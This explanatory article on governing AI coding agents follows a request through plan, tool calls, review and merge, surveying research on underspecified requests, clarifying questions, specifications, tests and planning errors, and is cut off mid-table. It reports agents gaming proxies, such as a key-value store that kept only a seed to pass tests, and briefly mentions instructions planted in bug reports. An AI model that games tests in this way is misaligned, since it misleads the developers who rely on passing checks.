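# Governing AI coding agents from human intent through plans to executed actions

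## How a coding agent turns a request into a change

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code, runs tests and returns a finished change. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, apply the term to tools that use a large language model and can call other tools to carry out development tasks. Calling other tools separates agents from the code completion of a few years ago, where a model proposed the next lines and a programmer accepted or ignored them. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, notes that an agent can go from a task description to a complete proposed change without anyone typing code.

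Most professional developers now use coding agents at least some of the time. JetBrains, which sells such agents, reports in *AI Coding Agents* (2026) that 90% of the more than 15,000 developers it surveyed used them at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals using agents at work in late April, up from 31% a year earlier.

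Someone who delegates work to a coding agent wants a particular outcome. That intent is translated several times before it becomes running code, and it can get lost at any step.

### The model and its harness

A language model on its own produces text but cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it, usually called the harness, does that. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback channels.

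A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the request and context, such as project instructions and the contents of a few files. The model replies with text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules, executes or refuses it, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. The recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one run is called the trajectory.

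The model is stateless, so even at the fortieth step it has only its training and the input the harness provides. A rule has no effect if it sits in a file the agent never opened or in a colleague's memory. Fu and colleagues distinguish human intent and the model's internal reasoning from code, although people can write parts of them down and programs can then act on what is written. A harness can enforce a rule about a file path because the path arrives as text in a fixed format, but it can't enforce what the developer meant in the same way.

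### One request, from purpose to merge

An invented example shows the stages. A company runs a nightly cleanup job that copies expired customer records to an archive and then deletes them from the main database. Copying takes 2 hours 20 minutes and deleting takes 40 minutes, for a total of three hours. A developer asks a coding agent to make the job finish in under an hour.

The **purpose**, which many writers call intent, is what the person wants to be true when the work is done, including conditions they did not state. Here the developer wants the job to run faster, but also wants every expired record to keep reaching the archive, because the company must retain those records. The purpose leaves no artefact of its own, so others can learn it only by asking. The developer may not be thinking about record retention at the time, but would answer at once if somebody raised it.

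The **stated task** is the form in which the purpose reaches the agent, such as a typed prompt, a ticket, a specification or a list of acceptance criteria. Anyone with access to the session or the ticket can read it. In this case it amounts to "make the nightly cleanup job finish in under an hour". It includes a time limit that a program can check, but it does not mention the archive.

Gaps of this kind are common. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) say that a typical failure of work with agents is quickly implementing something nobody has yet decided. In their example, an order system uses the status "cancelled" both for customers who changed their minds and for payments that timed out. Agents can quickly split the two across services, tests and documentation, but somebody still has to decide what happens when a payment succeeds just after the timeout.

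**Plan.** The plan is the agent's account of the steps it will take to carry out the stated task. Suppose the agent reads the job's code and logs and finds how long each step takes. Speeding up the deletion cannot be enough, since copying alone takes more than an hour. If deletion stays at 40 minutes, copying has to take less than 20, which means making it more than seven times faster. That may be possible, perhaps by copying many batches at once, but it would take substantial engineering work and the result is uncertain. Dropping the copying would bring the job to 40 minutes with one edit, so the agent plans to do that.

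A planning error is a mistake the agent makes while planning, so that even carrying out the plan correctly fails to achieve the purpose of the request. People can inspect the plan only if the agent wrote it down.

**Tool calls.** The agent reads some files, edits one and runs the tests. The permission rules allow all of these actions, as they would for almost any programming task. The actions form the trajectory, which is the artefact of this stage. The developer can follow it live, or read it afterwards if the harness saves it. A colleague who reviews the work later often has only the code.

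Wu and colleagues note that some actions have effects that never appear in the resulting code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret. The trajectory may be the only evidence of such harm. With the cleanup job, by contrast, the tool calls themselves do no damage, and all of the harm comes from running the code they produce.

**Code change.** The edit becomes a diff, a line-by-line display of what the agent added and removed, and then a commit, the permanent record of that diff in the project's history. Everyone with access to the code can inspect both. The tests pass because they check only that expired records are gone from the main database. The commit need not explain why the copying step existed or why it was removed. More generally, Wang and Liu write that a commit captures the code's history but not necessarily the intent that justifies the change.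 This diff is short, but *Agentic Much?* found that commits made with agents tend to be larger than those people write alone, and a missing step is harder to notice among many other edits.

**Review.** The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the project's main version. The pull request gathers the diff, a description, test results and comments for the project's other developers. Opening it usually triggers automatic checks for formatting problems, leftover to-do notes and existing functions that no longer work. By September 2026, agents were starting more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

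The cleanup job passes these checks. The request was for a run time of less than an hour, and the job takes 40 minutes. A reviewer who knows what the archive is for will object to the deleted lines, but one who compares the change with the stated task will find nothing wrong.

**Merge.** Someone with the necessary permission accepts the pull request, and the change joins the main version, from which the company puts it into operation. The artefact is a record of who merged what, and when. Most agent-made changes that reach a pull request are merged. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual figures, reports that 90% of pull requests that began with an agent in September 2026 were merged within two weeks, against about 86% of those with no sign of one. These figures don't show whether the agents' work was good or the reviews were light.

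Permission to merge is also different from authority to accept the consequences. Wang and Liu observe that a repository administrator may be able to merge code without formal authority over the business or safety risk it carries. The person responsible for record retention at this company probably never looks at pull requests. On the first night after the change goes live, the job deletes a batch of records that exist nowhere else.

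Drift is the difference between the finished change and the purpose of the request. It includes missing work, like the archive copies here, and additions that nobody requested. Drift can occur without any disobedience, as it did here, where the agent made a plan and followed it exactly.

### Written plans, unwritten plans and plans that change

A written plan is a text, usually a list of steps in a message or a file, that the agent produces before it changes anything. A person or a program can read it, flag problems in it, and save it to compare with what the agent does next. If the agent had written "remove the archive copy, run the tests, open a pull request", the developer might have caught the mistake in a few seconds.

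But an agent can plan without writing a plan. Current models commonly reason step by step before they act, and an agent can decide to drop the copying during that reasoning, between one tool call and the next. Some products display the reasoning, some display a summary, and some hide it. Even when the reasoning is displayed, it scrolls past while the agent works, mixed with ideas the model tried and abandoned, and never becomes a separate document that someone could approve. A written plan doesn't guarantee much either. "Remove redundant disk operations from the cleanup job" could describe the same fatal edit.

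Whether or not it writes its plan down, an agent can fix all the steps in advance or reconsider them after every result. The choice is awkward in the cleanup job because the agent could not know from the request alone that copying takes up most of the three hours. A plan fixed before the agent looked at anything would have to be something like "find the slowest part and speed it up", which is too vague for anyone to sensibly approve or reject.

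The same trade-off appears in security research. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses designs such as CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot redirect the agent. But such an agent does badly at tasks where the next step depends on what a tool returns, as it does in much of programming.

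A common compromise is to let the agent investigate without changing anything, then write a plan, then start making changes. Some products ask the developer to approve the plan before the changes start. The agent may still revise its approach later. For example, if a test fails at step four, it may do something the plan did not mention. A difference between the approved plan and the steps the agent takes is called a plan departure. A departure may be a sensible repair or the start of a problem, and knowing that one occurred is not enough to tell which.

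### The comparison with a compiler

Qu and colleagues compare this whole path to compilation. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a machine can execute, working in stages that each bring the code closer to those instructions. In the analogy, the user's intent is the source program, plans and tool calls are the intermediate forms, and the computer's operations are the output. Compilers have a well-understood standard of correctness called semantic preservation, which requires the compiled program to behave as the source program prescribes. CompCert, Xavier Leroy's C compiler, comes with a proof that it meets this standard from end to end. Qu and colleagues want a similar standard for agents, requiring execution to faithfully reflect what the user intended.

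The analogy is useful because it rules out a verdict based on one stage. They argue that an agent can choose the correct tool and still set off a malicious component, or run a well-confined component for the wrong reason.

The comparison with a compiler fails at the start of the path, because a compiler begins with a complete program that contains everything it has to preserve, while an agent begins with an incomplete request. "Finish in under an hour" doesn't mention an archive, so a translation that preserved its meaning perfectly could still produce the 40-minute job. The agent has to supply the missing conditions, and there is no text anyone could use to prove that it supplied the right ones.

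Qu and colleagues are mainly concerned with attacks, so their conditions require that actions trace back to a genuine user's instructions, that data stay within its proper bounds, that hostile material not sway the agent's judgement, and that tools do only what they are declared to do. The cleanup job arguably meets these conditions, because a genuine user made the request, nobody tampered with anything, no data leaked and every tool behaved as documented. The informal wording of the judgement condition does require the agent to reason from its user's objectives, and one could object that an agent which throws away records the company must keep has not done so. But the formal version requires only that the agent's decision stay the same when someone adds irrelevant material to the data it reads, and nobody did that here.

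### Controls at each stage

Plan review, action checks and traceability are three kinds of control over a coding agent. In plan review, a person or program examines a plan before the work begins. An action check allows, blocks or escalates a single tool call when the agent attempts it. Sandboxes work alongside these checks by limiting what a command can reach. Traceability means recording links from each requirement to the plan steps, code and tests that serve it.

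| Stage | Control | In the cleanup job |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Questions to the developer before work starts | "Must the expired records still reach the archive?" |
| Stated task | Acceptance criteria that include the unspoken conditions | Under one hour, and an archive copy of every deleted record |
| Plan | Plan review | The developer can reject the removal of copying before any edit |
| Tool calls | Action checks and sandboxes | Nothing to block: reading, editing and testing are all allowed |
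| Code change | Tests of the purpose as well as the stated task | A test that looks for the archive copies fails |
| Review | A reviewer who has the requirements, with traceability | The archive requirement no longer links to any code |
| Merge | Acceptance by someone with authority over the risk | The person who answers for record retention refuses |

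## Stating the purpose so that an agent can work from it

The developer who asked for a faster cleanup job could have added a page about batch sizes and database locks and still not mentioned the archive or told the agent that the company must keep the records. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a request as underspecified when it lacks information that even an expert would need to produce a successful solution. By that definition, the length of a request does not determine whether it is complete.

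### Why a request leaves the purpose open

Written requirements can fail to match what people want through omission, ambiguity, conflict or change, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The requirement "put and get values" omits that a value should survive a crash. "Prioritize VIP traffic" means one thing to a networking team and another to a billing team. A strict limit on response time can conflict with a rule that the system must encrypt every request, and the requirements may not specify which takes priority. A requirement that was once right becomes outdated when products or regulations change.

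The archive duty is an omission, but the cleanup job also involves a conflict. The people who run the database want it free by morning, while the person responsible for record retention wants every copy made, however long that takes. The company also hasn't decided whether, if the archive is unreachable one night, the job should delete the expired records anyway or leave them in the main database until the next run. The developer can't pass on a decision that hasn't been made, yet the agent's code will do one or the other.

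Teams dealt with such gaps before they used agents. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, observe that a developer whose ticket lacked detail remembered earlier discussions or could ask someone. An agent that doesn't ask either guesses or ignores the gap, and its result looks complete either way. They add that the person prompting the agent often doesn't know the answer, though a colleague from another discipline may. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the cleanup job, in which an agent tidying up a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

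### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel and colleagues describe these failures with a few symbols. *I* is what the responsible people want the running software to do, and *R* is the recorded requirements. *W* is the real world in which the software will run, and *M* is the set of assumptions about that world on which the tests rely. An agent keeps revising a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a test suite, accepts it:

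E(P, R, M) = pass

The **requirement gap** is the difference between *I* and *R*, and the **model gap** is the difference between *M* and *W*. Neither *I* nor *W* appears in the formula, so an agent can run the loop repeatedly without narrowing either gap.

Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent asked to speed one up increased its throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test, but its program no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated them predictably from a seed, so the program kept only the seed and recomputed each value on request. The requirements omitted that a store must keep what its clients give it, which is a requirement gap. The tests also used predictable values where real clients would send arbitrary ones, which is a model gap. Fixing one gap would not fix the other.

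The cleanup job could also have a model gap. Suppose the agent keeps the archive and speeds up the copying by sending many batches at once, and the tests pass against a small mock archive. If the real archive accepts only four connections at a time, the job may still take hours, even though the requirements are correct.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, even careful people cannot certify that they have closed the requirement gap by writing more. People find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the rule behind their judgement. They also find out what they want by using the software. For example, somebody may realise only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval. Nobody can list every situation in advance, and a program trained to predict people's judgements might match all the past ones and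 still get the next one wrong. Tightly bounded tasks are the exception. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is that it output (x + y) mod 256, the complete requirements fit on one line.

They conclude that agents can point out omissions and propose interpretations, but only authorised people can settle what stakeholders want. This is a claim about authority as well as ability. Even if an agent correctly guesses that the company would rather keep expired records for another day when the archive is down, the company has not yet decided to do so.

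Agents settle hundreds of small matters in every task, from variable names to the wording of error messages, that nobody wants to hear about. Krentsel and colleagues therefore let people delegate routine, bounded decisions. But someone has to separate the routine decisions from the consequential ones, and often that is the agent. Dropping the copying step, for example, could easily have passed for a routine optimisation.

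### Clarifying questions

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it or make an assumption. In most experiments that compare the two, researchers take a complete description of a software task, remove part of it and give the agent the rest. Another language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from the full description.

Agents fail much more often when a task description leaves out information. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) shortened descriptions of real software problems and found that an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 cases. Asking questions can recover part of such a loss. *Ambig-SWE* gave agents 500 problems in three conditions: the full description, a summary, and a summary plus a simulated user who could answer questions. Asking raised success by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4,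 which used the answers best, reached 89% of its score with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

But the models asked questions only because the researchers required it. Without an explicit instruction, they proceeded with the information they had, even when a great deal was missing. Most of them also couldn't tell a complete description from an incomplete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this with notable accuracy, at 89% and 84%. All these models are more than a year old, but newer ones haven't solved the problem. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

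Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, come closer to commercial work. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. In the standard procedure, the agent questions a simulated client for as long as it likes and then builds the software without further help. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. For two cheaper models, the researchers varied what the agent could find out:

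| Tasks passed (%) | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

The agents that guessed almost always failed. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the study, had a 67% pass rate after asking questions, but the researchers didn't run it without questions, so it is unknown how much guessing would lower that rate.

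The middle columns are more surprising, since permission to ask at any time looks like an advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps learning new facts while it codes may confuse assumptions it has abandoned with current requirements. This favours asking early, although the requirements in their tasks never changed. In the real client conversations behind the benchmark, on average 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss some of them.

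The agents also stopped asking too soon. On average, they ended their conversations with only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed, depending on the model.

These experiments favor asking questions because the simulated user knows every answer. The researchers had a complete description before they hid parts of it. In *SWE-Clar*, another model also checks the simulated user's replies. It sent back 561 of 4,418, and more than half of those were wrong. Real users rarely have someone checking their answers. The experiments also don't test cases where the agent needs knowledge that nobody has written down or a decision that nobody has made.

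Questions also lengthen the agent's run and take the person's time and attention. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4's average run grew from 65 steps to 75 when it could ask questions. *Asking What Matters* found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A small model trained in that study to ask only relevant and answerable questions matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8%, with an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) reports that its multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

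An agent therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking. *CONTRA* looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. An agent can often reduce the second kind by reading more code instead of asking. Some models in *Ambig-SWE* asked for file locations they could have looked up. A useful question must also be specific enough to help the agent and within the user's ability to answer. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the agent little to work with, while few users could describe the internal state of a cache manager. Krentsel and colleagues add that if nobody is available to answer, the agent should take only actions it can reverse.

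The question "Must the expired records still reach the archive?" does well on all these points. The answer would change the edit, the code shows that the job copies records but perhaps not why, the developer can answer at once, and a wrong guess destroys data. To ask it, the agent only has to notice that its plan removes something the request never mentioned, even if it doesn't know about the retention duty. But the developer needs to know about that duty to answer correctly. A developer who joined last month might reply that the copies look redundant, and the agent would then go ahead with more confidence.

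### Written specifications

In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification before the code, and the agent works from that file instead of from a chat. Acceptance criteria in the specification state the conditions the finished change has to meet. In the last column of the table, both models did far better with complete requirements than after asking, which suggests how much a good specification could help. Li and colleagues could supply complete requirements because they had records of real jobs, which somebody writing a specification for new work does not have.

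Evidence from practice is thinner. It comes largely from companies that sell the tools, according to Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and examined 266 active projects. They found that implementation detail in a specification may help the agent but also makes the document prone to going out of date. The practitioners described comparing specification and code mainly when a change was complete, and less as the code evolved afterwards, so a specification that was once accurate can later mislead an agent.

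A specification can at least show that a decision is still open. GitLab's *Spec-Driven Development (SDD)* (2026), a design document for a planned product, keeps a list of pending questions with each plan and a log of resolved and unresolved decisions. The question "What happens when the archive is down?" could stay on that list until somebody with the authority answers it. GitLab reports no results yet, and it has left an approval workflow out of the current phase, so listing a question won't by itself get it to the right person.

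Tacheny and colleagues use a procedure to try to bring in the right people. People from several disciplines analyse a proposed change, and others review it independently and write down their verdicts before anyone meets. An agent starts building only after these steps. About ten employees of one company have used the method on 19 changes, and most describe it as positive. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because nobody has yet compared their work with that of a team using another method.

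A common objection is that a detailed specification only moves the error from the code into the specification. If the developer asks an agent to expand the one-line request into a full document, the agent might add run-time targets, logging rules and a rollback procedure, but the archive would still be missing. A later reader might even think the omission was deliberate. Tacheny and colleagues describe one agent inflating a three-line need into a forty-page document and the next person's agent reducing it to five bullet points, without anybody reading the whole document.

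The objection is right about that case, because more text from the same source adds no knowledge of the purpose. It is weaker when someone with the missing knowledge reads the specification. A records manager who would never open a diff can see that a one-page description of the cleanup job doesn't mention the archive. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers 40 practices for writing and reviewing such documents, but quotes a practitioner who warns that "the spec cannot take responsibility for the future".

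For the cleanup job, the criterion would be "every record the job deletes has a readable copy in the archive". To include it, either the developer has to remember the archiving duty while writing, or the records manager has to read the draft. A broader criterion, "apart from its run time, the job does what it did before", would have worked without anyone thinking of the archive. But it would also preserve old bugs and rule out changes that nobody would mind.

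### Tests and formal conditions

*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that specifications in ordinary language, such as those GitHub's Spec Kit produces, improve traceability but are too informal for a program to check code against them. It proposes automatically translating intent into conditions that a machine can check, including ordinary tests, code contracts (conditions that a program checks as it runs), and full mathematical proofs. Tests and contracts work in common languages such as Python and Java.

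The cleanup job shows what the translation involves. Let *B* be the set of records in the main database before the run and *A* the set afterwards. Let *X* be the expired records in *B*, *C* the contents of the archive after the run, and *t* the run time. The stated task and the existing tests amount to two conditions:

- X ∩ A = ∅ (no expired record remains in the main database)
- t < 60 minutes

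The job that skips the copying satisfies both conditions but fails a third, B \ A ⊆ C, which requires every record that left the main database to be in the archive. A job that archived and deleted all the current customers' records as well as the expired ones would satisfy all three, so somebody has to add B \ A ⊆ X, which allows only expired records to leave.

Writing conditions this way also shows that nobody has decided what the job should do with expired records when the archive is unreachable. The job can't then both clear them from the main database and put every deleted record in the archive. This conflict is easy to miss in the sentence "archive expired records and then delete them", but a developer who tests the conditions with the archive switched off will find it.

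Tests can also catch cases where an agent understood a requirement but failed to implement it. Li and colleagues asked each model questions about the requirements and, in a separate run, tested the code it wrote. For 6.1% to 7.8% of requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the code failed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered that malformed historical data should raise an error, but its program converted an invalid empty input into a valid empty list and returned no results instead of raising an error.

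But ordinary tests only sample a program's behaviour. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, in which 7.8% of the patches graded correct failed the original developers' tests. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between what an evaluator accepts and what the requirements specify. A sound proof can close this gap for fixed requirements and assumptions, but it can't close the requirement gap or the model gap. If the requirements are wrong, the proof "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". The four conditions above, for example, don't require that anyone be able to read the archived copies in seven years.

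Whoever writes the archive test has to know that the archive matters. If the agent that wrote the job also writes the tests from the same request, it will probably leave the archive out of both. A second agent may not help, a point Krentsel and colleagues make about automated reviewers that work from the same incomplete documents. The test must also run against something that behaves like the real archive, or a job that fails in production would pass.

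### Making task, evidence and authority explicit

Questions, specifications and tests mostly concern what the software should do. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, also want an agent to establish what information it may rely on and who may decide. They propose turning each request into four written "contracts" before the agent acts. One of their examples is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting":

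- The **semantic** contract states the task, including who is travelling, when they must arrive and what counts as success.
- The **evidentiary** contract says which sources the agent may use, such as the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old.
- The **procedural** contract sets the method, including how to release a seat reservation if approval doesn't come.
- The **institutional** contract sets the authority. The agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the price difference stays under a cap, but an international trip needs approval.

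Armesto and Kolb define each contract's closure gap as one minus the probability that the contract is specific enough for the action in question. The largest gap determines what the agent should do next. If the task is unclear, the agent should ask, and if a source is out of date, it should find a current one. If the agent lacks authority, it should seek approval or stop. More reasoning helps when the contracts are clear but the agent hasn't found a good solution.

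The actions that satisfy all four contracts form a "delegation envelope". The agent acts freely inside it, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. When the agent can't be sure whether an action qualifies, it needs more confidence for more severe actions.

In the cleanup job, the semantic contract would state the time limit and the archive criterion. The evidentiary contract would name the current retention policy, so that the agent doesn't rely on an old comment in the code. The procedural contract could require a trial run on a copy of the database. The institutional contract might let the agent change how fast the job copies records, but require the retention officer's approval before the agent changes which records reach the archive.

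The advantage of that last rule over the other remedies is that the retention officer states it once and it then applies to every later request, including those from developers who have never heard of the duty. But something still has to recognise that an edit falls under the rule, which is harder if the agent describes the edit as removing redundant disk operations.

Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a company that develops related products, present a conceptual framework and report no experiments. They predict that when a request leaves a lot unspecified, filling the gaps will help more than extra reasoning. The *SWE-Clar* results fit this prediction, because the models ran at their highest reasoning setting and still passed only 5% or 6% of tasks when they had no client to question. However, Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning, and they tested missing requirements,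 not missing authority or unreliable evidence.

The two authors also concede that their method moves ambiguity into documents people can inspect rather than removing it. Four contracts for every small edit would be a heavy burden, and they warn that too much of this work can make a system unusable or shift labour onto reviewers.

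## How errors enter while the plan is being made

Suppose the developer has now talked to the records manager and rewritten the request. The cleanup job must finish in under an hour, and every record it deletes must have a readable copy in the archive. An agent can still turn this request into a plan that loses records.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates planning errors from execution errors. An agent makes a planning error when it gets the goal, constraints or dependencies wrong before it acts, as when it chooses the wrong module and then edits it correctly. An execution error occurs when the plan is valid but the agent doesn't turn it into the intended commands and edits, for example because it mistypes a file name.

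### Six kinds of planning error

A **false assumption** is an unchecked belief about the code or the machine it runs on. In the cleanup job, the agent might find a second nightly job that writes to the same archive, assume that this job already copies the expired records, and plan to remove the copying step as a duplicate. If the second job copies only invoices, the company loses its other expired records.

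*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. The agent ran one line that created the folder and then called sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, to add a group of users. The reply was "sudo: not found", which meant that sudo wasn't installed. It also implied that the folder already existed, because the agent had joined the commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. But the agent decided that it lacked permission to create the folder and built it somewhere else, with all the right settings.

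A **dropped constraint** is a condition in the stated task that the plan leaves out. For example, the agent might plan to speed up the copying by compressing the records into a format that the records office can't open, although the request says "readable". This differs from an ambiguous or incomplete request, where the condition never reaches the agent. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has a separate label for behaviour that the agent was told about but never built.

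A plan can also aim at a **proxy**, an easily measured stand-in for the goal. If a test compares the number of archived records with the number deleted, a plan to archive only each record's ID would pass. The key-value store that kept a seed instead of its clients' values had the same fault. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, notes that an agent building a Rubik's cube app might hard-code states of the cube instead of writing a solver.

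**Needless widening of scope** means planning work that the task doesn't call for. Asked to speed up the copying, the agent might also plan to upgrade the database driver and rewrite the error handling. Each addition can break something and gives the reviewer more to read.

A plan can have the **wrong decomposition or order** even when every step is correct on its own. The agent could split the cleanup into one job that copies records and another that deletes them. Both pass their tests, but nothing makes the second wait for the first, so if copying runs slowly, the second job deletes records that the first hasn't copied yet. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in agents that handle email, calendars and customer service rather than code, such as cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible for cancellation. Among the stronger models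 tested, 52% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a required tool call.

Finally, an agent can reason soundly from **misleading or hostile context**. It may read an old code comment that the company has closed the archive, or a bug report in which an attacker has planted an instruction. This differs from a false assumption, where the agent goes beyond what it has read, because here the agent believes something it read but should not have trusted. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* that a change to the prompt, the project's instruction files or the conversation history can alter an agent's assumptions and therefore the code it writes.

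The harness can also mislead the agent. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the commands agents issued on Windows machines with the commands that arrived. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. An agent that gets an error message for a command it wrote correctly may abandon a sound approach.

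These kinds of error overlap. An agent that believes the old comment and removes the copying step has planned from misleading context, made a false assumption and dropped a constraint.

### How an early error passes into later steps

Once a false belief is in the plan, the steps that follow from it can look reasonable. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a project folder managed by git, a program that tracks changes to code. At step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without an error message. A successful move prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it had worked. It spent the next twenty steps building the site in the wrong place, and someone who looked only at step 15 would have seen it doing what it had been asked to do. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

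Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. In the median run, the agent had a single step to correct course before the point after which the annotators saw no recovery. The annotators judged which errors were decisive in hindsight, knowing how each run ended.

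A run can still succeed after an early mistake, however. Among the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed a problem but mostly kept trying to fix the wrong cause. These runs account for 39% of all the steps that agents took after recovery was no longer possible.

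Errors also pass from one request to the next. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended the same software over several stages. They succeeded at 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Difficult features probably explain part of that gap, since they are difficult at every stage. Still, an analysis of the trajectories found inherited defects in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. *ChainSWE* (2026), which gave agents several bugs to fix in a row, attributes 48% of failures on the second and third bugs to the chain rather than to the bug being fixed.

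*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from real project histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good to build on as human code, so the problem was mistakes the agent had failed to notice. Agents recovered part of the loss when they were told once, from outside, that something was wrong, but not when they were given a fresh start without that message.

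All three chain studies include ordinary coding errors as well as planning errors. But either kind becomes a planning problem at the next request, because the agent takes the existing code as given and builds on it.

### What the failure studies count

Researchers have sorted thousands of failed runs by cause, and their estimates of the share that involve planning errors range from about 1% to nearly half. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they define and detect these errors.

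The most careful labelling comes from Zhao and colleagues. The model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people independently reviewed the whole trajectory and settled disagreements by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Starting from the same draft may have made the two reviewers more likely to agree. False premises caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, gaps in knowledge 24.0%, and neglect of an explicit requirement 14.9%.

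The study has no planning category. False premises and neglected requirements together total 45.6%, but this is at best a rough estimate of planning errors, because an agent can adopt a false premise or forget a requirement long after it has made its plan. The study also used models that are now more than a year old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They tested 28 combinations of model and harness on 100 large tasks, each of which began with a written design proposal. They counted each failed task as one unit and divided it among the faults they found. Planning faults accounted for between 0.6 and 10.5 units, depending on the agent. Failure to find all the relevant code accounted for 30.9 units on average, and faulty editing for 25.3.

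A program assigned most of the labels for missed code by comparing the files an agent changed with those in the human solution. The comparison could show that the agent had missed a module, but not why. If the plan never mentioned that module, the failure began in planning, but the program still recorded it as a failure to find code.

A second experiment in the same study supports this reading. Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of files and interfaces taken from the human solution, and the share of tasks they solved rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. The best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from 14% to 34%. Working out what to change was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it, because even with the list the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks.

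*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday work rather than benchmarks, using model-based classifiers on about 42,900 sessions at Meta. The agent didn't follow instructions in 15.95% of sessions, made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%, and repeatedly failed to use its tools properly in 14.02%. These are shares of all sessions, including successful ones, so they can't be compared directly with shares of failures. They also don't show when the errors arose. An agent that ignores an instruction may have left it out of the plan, or included it and then failed to carry it out.

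*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) is a manual analysis of 150 software issues that at least one tool had failed to resolve. It divides the work into locating the problem, repairing it, and iterating and validating, so a planning error has to be classified under one of those three stages.

| Study | Cases | Who assigned the labels | Nearest measure of planning errors |
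|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed runs | Two people per run, with a model's draft | 30.7% false premises, 14.9% neglected requirements |
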